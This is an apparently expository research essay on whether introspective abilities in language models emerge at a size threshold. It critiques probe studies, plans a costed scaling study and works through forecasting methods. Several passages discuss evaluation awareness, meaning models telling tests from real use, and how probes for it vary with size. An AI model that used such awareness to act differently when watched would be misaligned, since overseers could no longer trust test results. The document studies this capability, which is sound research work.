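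In the other task, choosing the stronger of two injections, the models averaged 30.2%, 41.6% and 44.1%, in order of size. Oddly, the averages rise with size but stay below the 50% expected from guessing, and no model has an onset by this measure. Perhaps the strongest injections disrupt the smaller models' answers more. A tester could report either that introspection improves with size or that there is none, depending on whether they looked only at the slope or only for scores above guessing.

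### A phase transition with no models near it

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* that a model's representations of its own situation go through a phase transition at about 10 billion parameters. They put one of two sentences before a question, for example one saying that the answer will be scored or one saying that a friend is asking casually. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the model's activations. They used six pairs of sentences, on subjects such as the model's own ability, the risk of a mistake and the reader's expertise. The accuracy below is the average over the six pairs, using the best layer for each.

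| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 14 billion | 85% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 100% |

The second model is 23 times as large as the first, with none in between, so these scores are consistent with a steady rise, a jump at 1 billion parameters or a jump at 13 billion. If anything, the Qwen scores rise fastest after the supposed transition, by about 14 points per doubling between 14 and 30 billion parameters, compared with 5 before that.

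Sorting the models by active parameters weakens the claim further. In that order, the scores are 63%, 100%, 85%, 74% and 100%. A model with 3 billion active parameters beats one with 14 billion, so no threshold near 10 billion can separate the good scores from the bad.

The scores for the two largest models also seem to rest on very few prompts. Every per-layer figure for these models is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests seven test prompts, whereas the smallest model's figures fit the 80 that the paper's method implies. With seven prompts, a probe that guesses at random gets at least five right 23% of the time. Since the team reported the best of many layers, luck could easily explain Llama's 71% on three of the six pairs, but not the large Qwen model's perfect scores at layer after layer.

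More basically, the probes may be detecting traces of the prompt's wording rather than anything about the model itself, since each pair of labels corresponds to two fixed sentences. A program that searched the prompt for the word "scored" would tell the first pair apart perfectly. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, one probe was already 100% accurate after a single layer and another was 99% accurate, though one layer can do little of the computation a network would need to represent its own situation.

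Li and colleagues reply to a similar worry by showing that probes trained on mathematics and exam questions also worked on trivia questions, with an average accuracy of 81% across all the Qwen models. But the trivia questions came with the same introductory sentences, so traces of those words would have carried over too. Accuracy on trivia also declined above 14 billion parameters, from a peak of 94% to 80% and 75% in the two larger Qwen models.

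They also pushed the activations of the 14-billion-parameter model towards "expert" or towards "often makes mistakes". Its accuracy on mathematics was 44% when pushed towards "expert" and 25% when pushed towards "often makes mistakes". There were only 16 questions, so the difference is between seven right answers and four, which is weak evidence that the model uses the information.

The smallest model provides the clearest sign that a probe's threshold can differ from a model's. The probe did no better than chance, scoring exactly 50%, at identifying whether this model had been instructed to be precise or to explore freely. Yet the model's replies to the two instructions were plainly different, so it was using information that the probe failed to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out more generally that changes in behaviour and changes inside a network need not happen together.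 It also uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, whether or not it is abrupt. The larger Qwen models may well have gone through a phase transition in that loose sense, but we can't tell where from these five models.

Two changes would make the experiment much more informative. The tester could train the probe on one set of sentences and test it on paraphrases that share none of the important words. The tester could also add sentences about someone else, such as "another model's answer will be scored", and check whether the probe distinguishes them from sentences about the model itself.

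### What more sizes can do to a trend

Li and colleagues' first pair of sentences concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, had found that probes for it improve with size along a smooth curve. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, objected that the 2025 study typically had only one or two sizes from each family, and tested more. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is guessing:

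| Family | Scores, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B) | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |

Qwen's scores rise from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and then fall at 7 billion, so testing only two of these sizes could have shown either a rise or a fall. Gemma's scores fall with each increase in size. When Manek asked the Gemma models directly whether each prompt came from a test, their accuracy also fell, from 77% in the smallest model to 51% in the largest.

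The probe's best layer also varied with model size. It was one of the last in the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and one of the first in the two largest. Probing every model two thirds of the way up would therefore have measured something different at each size. As with Li and colleagues' probes, success in the first few layers may mean that the probe is detecting the wording. Because there is only one model per size, some of the ups and downs may come from the seed or from differences in training.

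### How many trials an onset needs

The number of trials affects whether a score is reliably above its control, and so where the onset lies. Suppose the 3-billion-parameter Llama's true rate of finding the altered sentence is its average, 14.4%. In 100 trials, a guessing model gets about 10 right and has only a 4% chance of getting 16 or more, so a tester might reasonably require 16. The Llama model would reach 16 about 37% of the time. In 1,000 trials, the equivalent requirement is 117, or 11.7%, and the model would meet it more than 99% of the time.

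If the tester gave each of the three Llama models 100 trials, the onset would come out at 3 billion parameters about 37% of the time, at 8 billion about 40% of the time, and not at all the remaining 23% of the time. With 1,000 trials each, it would almost always be at 3 billion. Larger studies will therefore tend to report onsets at smaller model sizes, and two studies of the same models can disagree simply because they ran different numbers of trials.

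Detecting a true advantage of 4.4 points 80% of the time takes about 320 trials, and detecting one half as large takes about 1,200. With enough trials, even an advantage of a tenth of a point would be detectable. Requiring the advantage to exceed a margin fixed in advance avoids this problem. With a margin of 10 points, none of the three averages shows an onset, regardless of the number of trials, but the onset in the best scores is still between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

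### Fitting the curve

Before fitting anything, the tester should split combined scores into their parts and, where possible, use probabilities instead of passes and failures. Sizes go on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts as one step. The tester then fits three curves. The simplest is a straight line:

score = *a* + *b* × log₂ *N*.

A smooth S-curve starts at the guessing rate *g*, levels off at a ceiling *m*, and is halfway between them at size *N*₀:

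score = *g* + (*m* − *g*) ÷ (1 + e^(−*k* × log₂(*N*/*N*₀))).

A large *k* makes the rise steep. A changepoint model has a break at some size *T*. In the version for a bend, the score equals *g* up to *T* and then rises along a line:

score = *g* + *b* × log₂(*N*/*T*) for sizes above *T*.

In the version for a jump, the score is flat on both sides of *T* but at different heights.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits the measured scores better, so the comparison has to use sizes that played no part in the fitting. Suppose guessing scores 50% and the tester has these results:

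| Parameters | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 51% | 49% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

For a model with 64 billion parameters, the straight line predicts 68%, the S-curve about 86% and the bend 80%. The jump predicts 65%, the average of the last two scores. If the model then scores 79% in 1,000 trials, the bend has done best, and the others are off by more than the roughly 3 points that chance could explain. With only 100 trials, chance could explain about 8 points, so the S-curve would still be possible. The tester should also leave out each of the other sizes in turn and predict its score from the rest.

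This procedure requires more model sizes than most studies include. With three sizes, a bend or an S-curve can pass through every point, leaving no points to test the fit. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) used four and fitted only a straight line to avoid overinterpreting them. The procedure needs at least six sizes, and at least two should lie on each side of any suspected break.

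Some researchers use a quicker measure called breakthroughness, which divides the total rise by the size of a typical step. Scores of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% give a breakthroughness of 3. Scores of 10.0%, 10.1%, 10.1% and 12.0% give 20, even though the total rise is only 2 percentage points. Breakthroughness is therefore useful for choosing which curves to examine more closely, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a curve contains a threshold.

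The changepoint models have an unfair advantage because their break can go wherever it best fits the noise. To measure this advantage, the tester can generate 1,000 sets of scores from the fitted straight line, with as much random error as the real number of trials would produce, and run the whole comparison on each set. If a changepoint model wins in 200 of these sets, a win on the real data is only weak evidence of a threshold.

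The next step is to repeat the training with other seeds. If 20% of models of a given size succeed, five runs will all fail 33% of the time, ten runs 11% and twenty runs 1%. The tester should publish every run's score and the share that succeeded, because a size at which all models are mediocre can have the same average as one at which half are excellent. Training many large models from scratch is too expensive, but Zhao and colleagues found a cheaper substitute. They took Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output step to random numbers, and trained each model further from 80 different starts. On one mixture of text, the smaller model's versions split into two groups by their scores on exam questions, while the larger model's versions all did about as well as guessing or better. This method captures only some of the random variation in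 a full training run, but it is much better than testing a single model.

The last step is to correct for having chosen the best setting. The tester can retest that setting on concepts not used to choose it, and search equally hard at every model size. The tester can also run the same search on untouched trials, where there is nothing to find, to measure how high the best score gets by luck. The best score from the real trials has to be higher than that.

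### Outcomes to allow for

A plan that only asks where the threshold lies will find one. The tester's advance note should therefore cover each of these outcomes:

| Outcome | What the scores would look like | A possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the tested range | No size beats its control by the margin | Untrained models from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, judging their own grammatical preferences |
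| Onset below the range | The smallest model already passes | Gemma 4 at 2 billion parameters, comparing injections |
| Steady rise | The straight line predicts the missing sizes best | Llama's average scores, though three sizes can't confirm it |
| Bend | Flat, then rising | Exam questions plotted against loss |
| Jump | Two levels with a break between them, in most seeds and under a smooth score | Llama's best scores, with the same caution |
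| Several thresholds | Parts of a score start at different sizes, or one curve breaks twice | Addition, where some models succeed from three layers but most do so only at larger sizes |
| Decline with size | The slope is negative, or the score falls and recovers | Evaluation awareness in Gemma 2; counting in small transformers |
| Different trends in different families | Each family has its own best curve | Self-monitoring, which seemed to rise, fall or stay level depending on the family |
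| Undecided | Two or more curves predict the missing sizes about equally well | Li and colleagues' probes |

The last outcome is likely to be the most common, since few model families have six sizes and almost none have several seeds. A tester can still report the range in which an onset must lie. For Li and colleagues' probes, even if they detect a self-state, that range is 0.6 to 14 billion total parameters.

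## A worked study plan and the forecast it could support

A university group could avoid most of these problems for about $2,000 in computing by studying models that others have already trained. Suppose the group wants to know how large a model must be to detect a change in its own activations, and whether the answer helps predict what later models will do.

### Choosing the models

The group needs at least six sizes trained by one recipe, with several seeds and with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. These are the main candidates:

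| Family | Sizes | Pretraining checkpoints | A version from each stage of post-training | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | Ten, 14 million to 12 billion | Yes | No | Ten at each of the five smallest sizes |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | Yes | Yes | One |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Yes | Yes | One |
| Qwen3.5 | Eight, 0.8 to 397 billion | No | No | One |
| Delphi (2026) | Many, up to 25 billion | Yes | No | Several at the three largest budgets |

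*PolyPythias* (2025) supplied most of the Pythia seeds and found training largely stable across them, with some exceptions. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the OLMo 2 versions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the Qwen3.5 sizes. The older Qwen3 family also lacks public checkpoints.

Delphi, a set of models that Marin develops in the open, suits the main experiment best. The model page *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes a single recipe for budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. The largest run trained 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, or 24 tokens per parameter. If the best models at smaller budgets have the same ratio, their training compute is 6 × *N* × 24*N* = 144*N*², so a budget of 10²¹ operations gives *N* ≈ 2.6 billion. The study can then use eight models with roughly 0.14, 0.26, 0.46, 0.83, 1.4, 2.6, 8.3 and 25 billion parameters, with three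 seeds of each of the largest three.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model on that page is a useful addition. It took 3 × 10²⁰ operations to train, about the same as the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but was trained on only 7 billion tokens. This allows a comparison between two models that differ almost fivefold in parameters at about the same compute.

The study uses two other model families for side questions. OLMo 2 shows what each stage of post-training does at four model sizes, and Pythia shows how a 2023 training recipe compares with one from 2026.

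### One ability and one score

The study measures whether a model can find which of ten sentences contains an injected concept, as in the tests by Hahami and colleagues. This task suits base models because they only have to complete a line of text. It also takes little compute, since a trial needs one pass through the network and no judge.

The primary score is the share of trials on which the model gives the right sentence number. Guessing would score 10%. The onset is the smallest model size at which the score's entire 95% confidence interval lies above 20%.

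The number of concepts matters more than the number of trials. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) compared two sets of concepts, and Gemma 3 12B gave the right position 84% of the time for one set and 18% for the other. If half of all concepts were like the first set and half like the second, a concept's success rate would typically be 33 points from the average. An average over four concepts could easily be off by 32 points, while an average over 200 would usually be within 5 points. The large Qwen2.5 sweep by the blogger ostegm used only four concepts. Across the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, net detection averaged 17 points for "ocean" and 66 for "silence".

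The group therefore uses 200 concepts in all ten positions, which makes 2,000 trials. It chooses the depth and strength of the injection beforehand, on 50 other concepts, by trying 8 depths and 5 strengths (20,000 trials). Four controls from the checklist for injection tests take another 2,000 trials each:

- a random vector replaces the concept;
- one of the other sentences contains typing errors, as a decoy;
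- the question asks which sentence is the most unusual;
- the model has to pick the injected concept from a list of ten.

That comes to 30,000 trials for each version of each model. The group also records the probability the model assigns to the right number. Marin reports that below about 10²¹ operations, pass-or-fail scores on standard benchmarks stay near chance even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

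### How much help each model gets

The group first tests every model before any fine-tuning, using the same four wordings of the question. It then fine-tunes each Delphi model on 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples in separate runs, trying four learning rates (which set how far each correction moves the parameters) and five seeds for each amount. Every model size gets the same number of attempts.

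The examples should use real concepts injected at varied depths. With Llama 1B, Hahami and colleagues reached 60.6% this way, but only 28.2% when they injected at a single layer and 14.9% when they trained on random vectors.

With five amounts of training and five seeds, plus the untrained model, there are 26 versions of each model to test.

### What it costs

Testing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and fine-tuning takes six. A prompt has about 250 tokens. The Delphi models have about 118 billion parameters in total, including the extra seeds and the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

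| Part of the study | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Testing Delphi | 118 billion × 26 versions × 30,000 trials × 250 tokens × 2 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Fine-tuning Delphi | 118 billion × 20 runs × 4,430 examples × 3 rounds × 250 tokens × 6 | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Ten checkpoints of the 2.6-billion model | The same testing and fine-tuning on 26 billion parameters | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| OLMo 2 and Pythia, without fine-tuning | 237 billion × 30,000 trials × 250 tokens × 2 | 0.4 × 10¹⁹ |
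| Total | | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

An A100, a common data-centre chip, can do about 10¹⁴ operations a second at a third of its top speed. At that rate the study would take 1.2 million seconds, or about 330 hours. At $2 an hour that is about $670, and tripling that to allow for mistakes and slow software gives $2,000. The researchers' time would cost far more. The much smaller run in *Same size, different mind*, on seven models, cost about $20.

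Training one more seed of the 25-billion-parameter model would take 10²³ operations and cost about $550,000 at the same speed and price. A university group therefore depends on the seeds that developers release.

### What rival views would predict

Before the first run, the group asks people who hold different views to write down what they expect. These predictions are a guess at what they might say:

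| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The ability comes with size, as Hahami and colleagues suggest | Untrained Delphi models fail below 1 billion parameters and pass from 2.6 billion |
| It comes from post-training, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests | No base model passes, and OLMo 2 improves at the preference-training stage at every size |
| Models notice anything odd, as Singh and colleagues suggest | Models that pass choose the decoy about as often as the altered sentence |
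| Models detect a disturbance but not its content, as in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* | Models that locate the sentence still do little better than guessing at naming the concept |
| Pretraining loss matters and size doesn't, as Du and colleagues found for other abilities | All Delphi models lie on one curve against loss, and the 1.4-billion model beats the 6.7-billion one |
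| Scoring creates the jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued | The probability of the right number rises steadily even if the share of right answers jumps |

People who attribute success to size and people who think models only notice oddities could expect the same main scores, so the study can't distinguish these views without the decoys. The post-training view is harder to test fairly here. The evidence for it comes from asking models whether they detect anything, a task on which Lindsey found no net detection in base models, but locating a sentence may not need the same training. Zhang and colleagues' threshold for self-improvement can't be used to predict the results, because it requires a far more complete self-description than this test does.

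### Predicting an ability that no model yet has

If every model scores at chance without fine-tuning on the task, those scores give almost no hint of when performance will rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to estimate this point. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and this effect grows with the number of examples. They measured how the point at which the ability appeared shifted with the number of examples, then extrapolated back to almost none.

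They treated the onset as a bend in the score at some pretraining loss *E*. With *D* fine-tuning examples, the bend comes at

*E*(*D*) = *C* + *k* × (ln *D*)^*a*,

where *C*, *k* and *a* come from fitting the scores. Suppose *a* is 1 and the bend comes at a loss of 2.94 with 3,000 examples, 2.76 with 300 and 2.57 with 30. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers it by about 0.18. Continuing the line to a single example puts the bend at about 2.30, which is the forecast for models without fine-tuning. A scaling law then converts that loss into a size.

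Snell and colleagues tested this on four abilities that larger models were already known to have. They fitted the curve using only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared the forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion ones. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked:

| Task | Compute of the first model to succeed, relative to the largest model needed for the forecast |
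|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

If the training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a fourfold increase in compute only doubles the parameters. Forecasts from the 2.6-billion-parameter run in the Delphi study might therefore extend to models of about 5 billion parameters, short of the next size, 8.3 billion. The group should still register forecasts for the 8.3- and 25-billion-parameter models before testing them.

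The method may also work less well for introspection. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning shifts the onset. Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may install a mechanism made for one task. If so, the shift would show how easily a model learns the test, and the ability might never appear unprompted at any size. If preference training produces the ability, pretraining loss won't predict it either.

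The group should also leave out checkpoints from the first few percent of training, when a model's activations can hold information that its output step can't yet use. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found this in a very early checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Replacing that checkpoint's output step with one from a slightly later checkpoint lowered the loss by 1.50.

Later work has extended forecasting in other directions, though neither of the two papers described here concerns introspection. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used an earlier change inside the network to predict when individual training runs would develop induction heads, the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence. It included runs in which the ability could not develop, to count false alarms. The introspection group can copy this by fine-tuning some models on shuffled answers,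 where any forecast of an onset would be a false alarm. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a measure that can detect very rare successes, so a small model need not score zero.

### Why a threshold in parameters moves

Snell and colleagues also forecast how large models built like Meta's Llama 2 would have to be to begin solving APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They estimated 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Much smaller models can now solve many such problems. The forecast assumed that Meta would keep the same training text, so these models don't refute it, but they show how quickly an estimate in parameters can go out of date.

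In the usual scaling law, a network with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens has a loss of *aN*^(−α) + *bD*^(−β), where *a*, *b*, α and β are constants, so more tokens can make up for fewer parameters. Better text and better network designs can too, because they improve the constants.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured the trend in *Densing Law of LLMs* by training a series of reference models and estimating the size at which a reference model would match a given model's scores. The given model's capability density is that size divided by its actual size, so a 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open base models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ 3.3) ≈ 12 each year.

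Memory for facts follows a different pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts, which a network has to store because it can't work them out. Across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models recalled no more for their size than older ones, and the data clearly ruled out the rate of improvement that the density trend implies.

Locating a disturbance is presumably more like a skill than a store of facts, so its threshold could fall. It would probably fall more slowly than the benchmark trend, because developers work hard to raise benchmark scores and have no reason to train for this test. Knowing which subjects one is bad at may depend more on stored facts.

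### Closed models, memory and design

Leading laboratories don't publish the sizes of their models, so it is hard to tell whether those models exceed a threshold. Li's questions can be used to estimate size roughly, because recall of obscure facts rises with total parameters in models of known size. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. If a study put an onset at 300 billion parameters and a closed model's estimated size was 500 billion, the real size could be anywhere from about 170 billion to 1.5 trillion, which is too wide a range to tell whether the model was above the onset. The method may also underestimate the size of models that refuse many questions.

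Injection tests also need access to a model's activations, which outsiders have only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models in general capability by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag in introspection could be quite different, since post-training affects introspection so strongly. Outsiders can still give closed models tests that need only questions and answers, such as having them bet on their own answers.

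A model's design may matter more than its size. Snell and colleagues caution that their forecasts may not apply to networks that aren't transformers, or to models trained to imitate a larger one. A system that keeps notes between conversations could look up how often it has failed at long multiplication, and so predict its own errors better without added parameters. Notes may not be enough, since Wang's models attempted tasks in their weak subjects about as often after seeing their own scores. Notes also wouldn't help with an injection made partway through a prompt. The Delphi results would therefore apply only to transformers of a similar design working without notes.

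### One forecast

Suppose the untrained 1.4-billion-parameter Delphi model fails the test and the 2.6-billion one passes. The group wants to predict the onset in a leading open family released a year later. Three things are uncertain:

- **The true crossing in Delphi.** It lies between 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1.9 billion, and the ends are a factor of 1.4 away.
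- **Differences between families and seeds.** A factor of 2 either way is a guess, since few families have had the same test.
- **A year of better training.** The onset might not move, or it might fall by a factor of 12. The midpoint is a fall by a factor of 3.5, and the ends are another factor of 3.5 away.

The central forecast is 1.9 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.54 billion parameters. If each range is a 90% interval and the three are independent, the group can combine them by taking logarithms, squaring, adding and taking the square root. The result is a factor of about 4.4 either way, or an interval from 0.12 to 2.4 billion. Removing one uncertainty at a time shows how much each contributes:

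| Uncertainty removed | 90% interval (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 to 2.4 |
| True crossing in Delphi | 0.13 to 2.3 |
| Families and seeds | 0.15 to 2.0 |
| Effect of better training | 0.25 to 1.2 |

Uncertainty about how much better training will reduce the required size widens the forecast most. If training didn't improve, the interval would be 0.9 to 4.1 billion parameters. If the required size halved every 3.3 months, it would be 0.07 to 0.33 billion, which doesn't overlap with the first interval. Testing more Delphi models between 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters would hardly narrow the forecast.

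The Pythia models are about three years older than Delphi, so testing them could help show whether the onset has moved. If it hasn't, the Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more should pass. If it has halved every 3.3 months, the onset in 2023 would have been about 1,900 times higher, in the trillions of parameters, and every Pythia model should fail. The comparison is rough, because the density trend follows the best models of each date and neither family was built to be among them. A pass at 2.8 billion would still be strong evidence against that rate, and testing all ten Pythia models without fine-tuning would cost only a few dollars.
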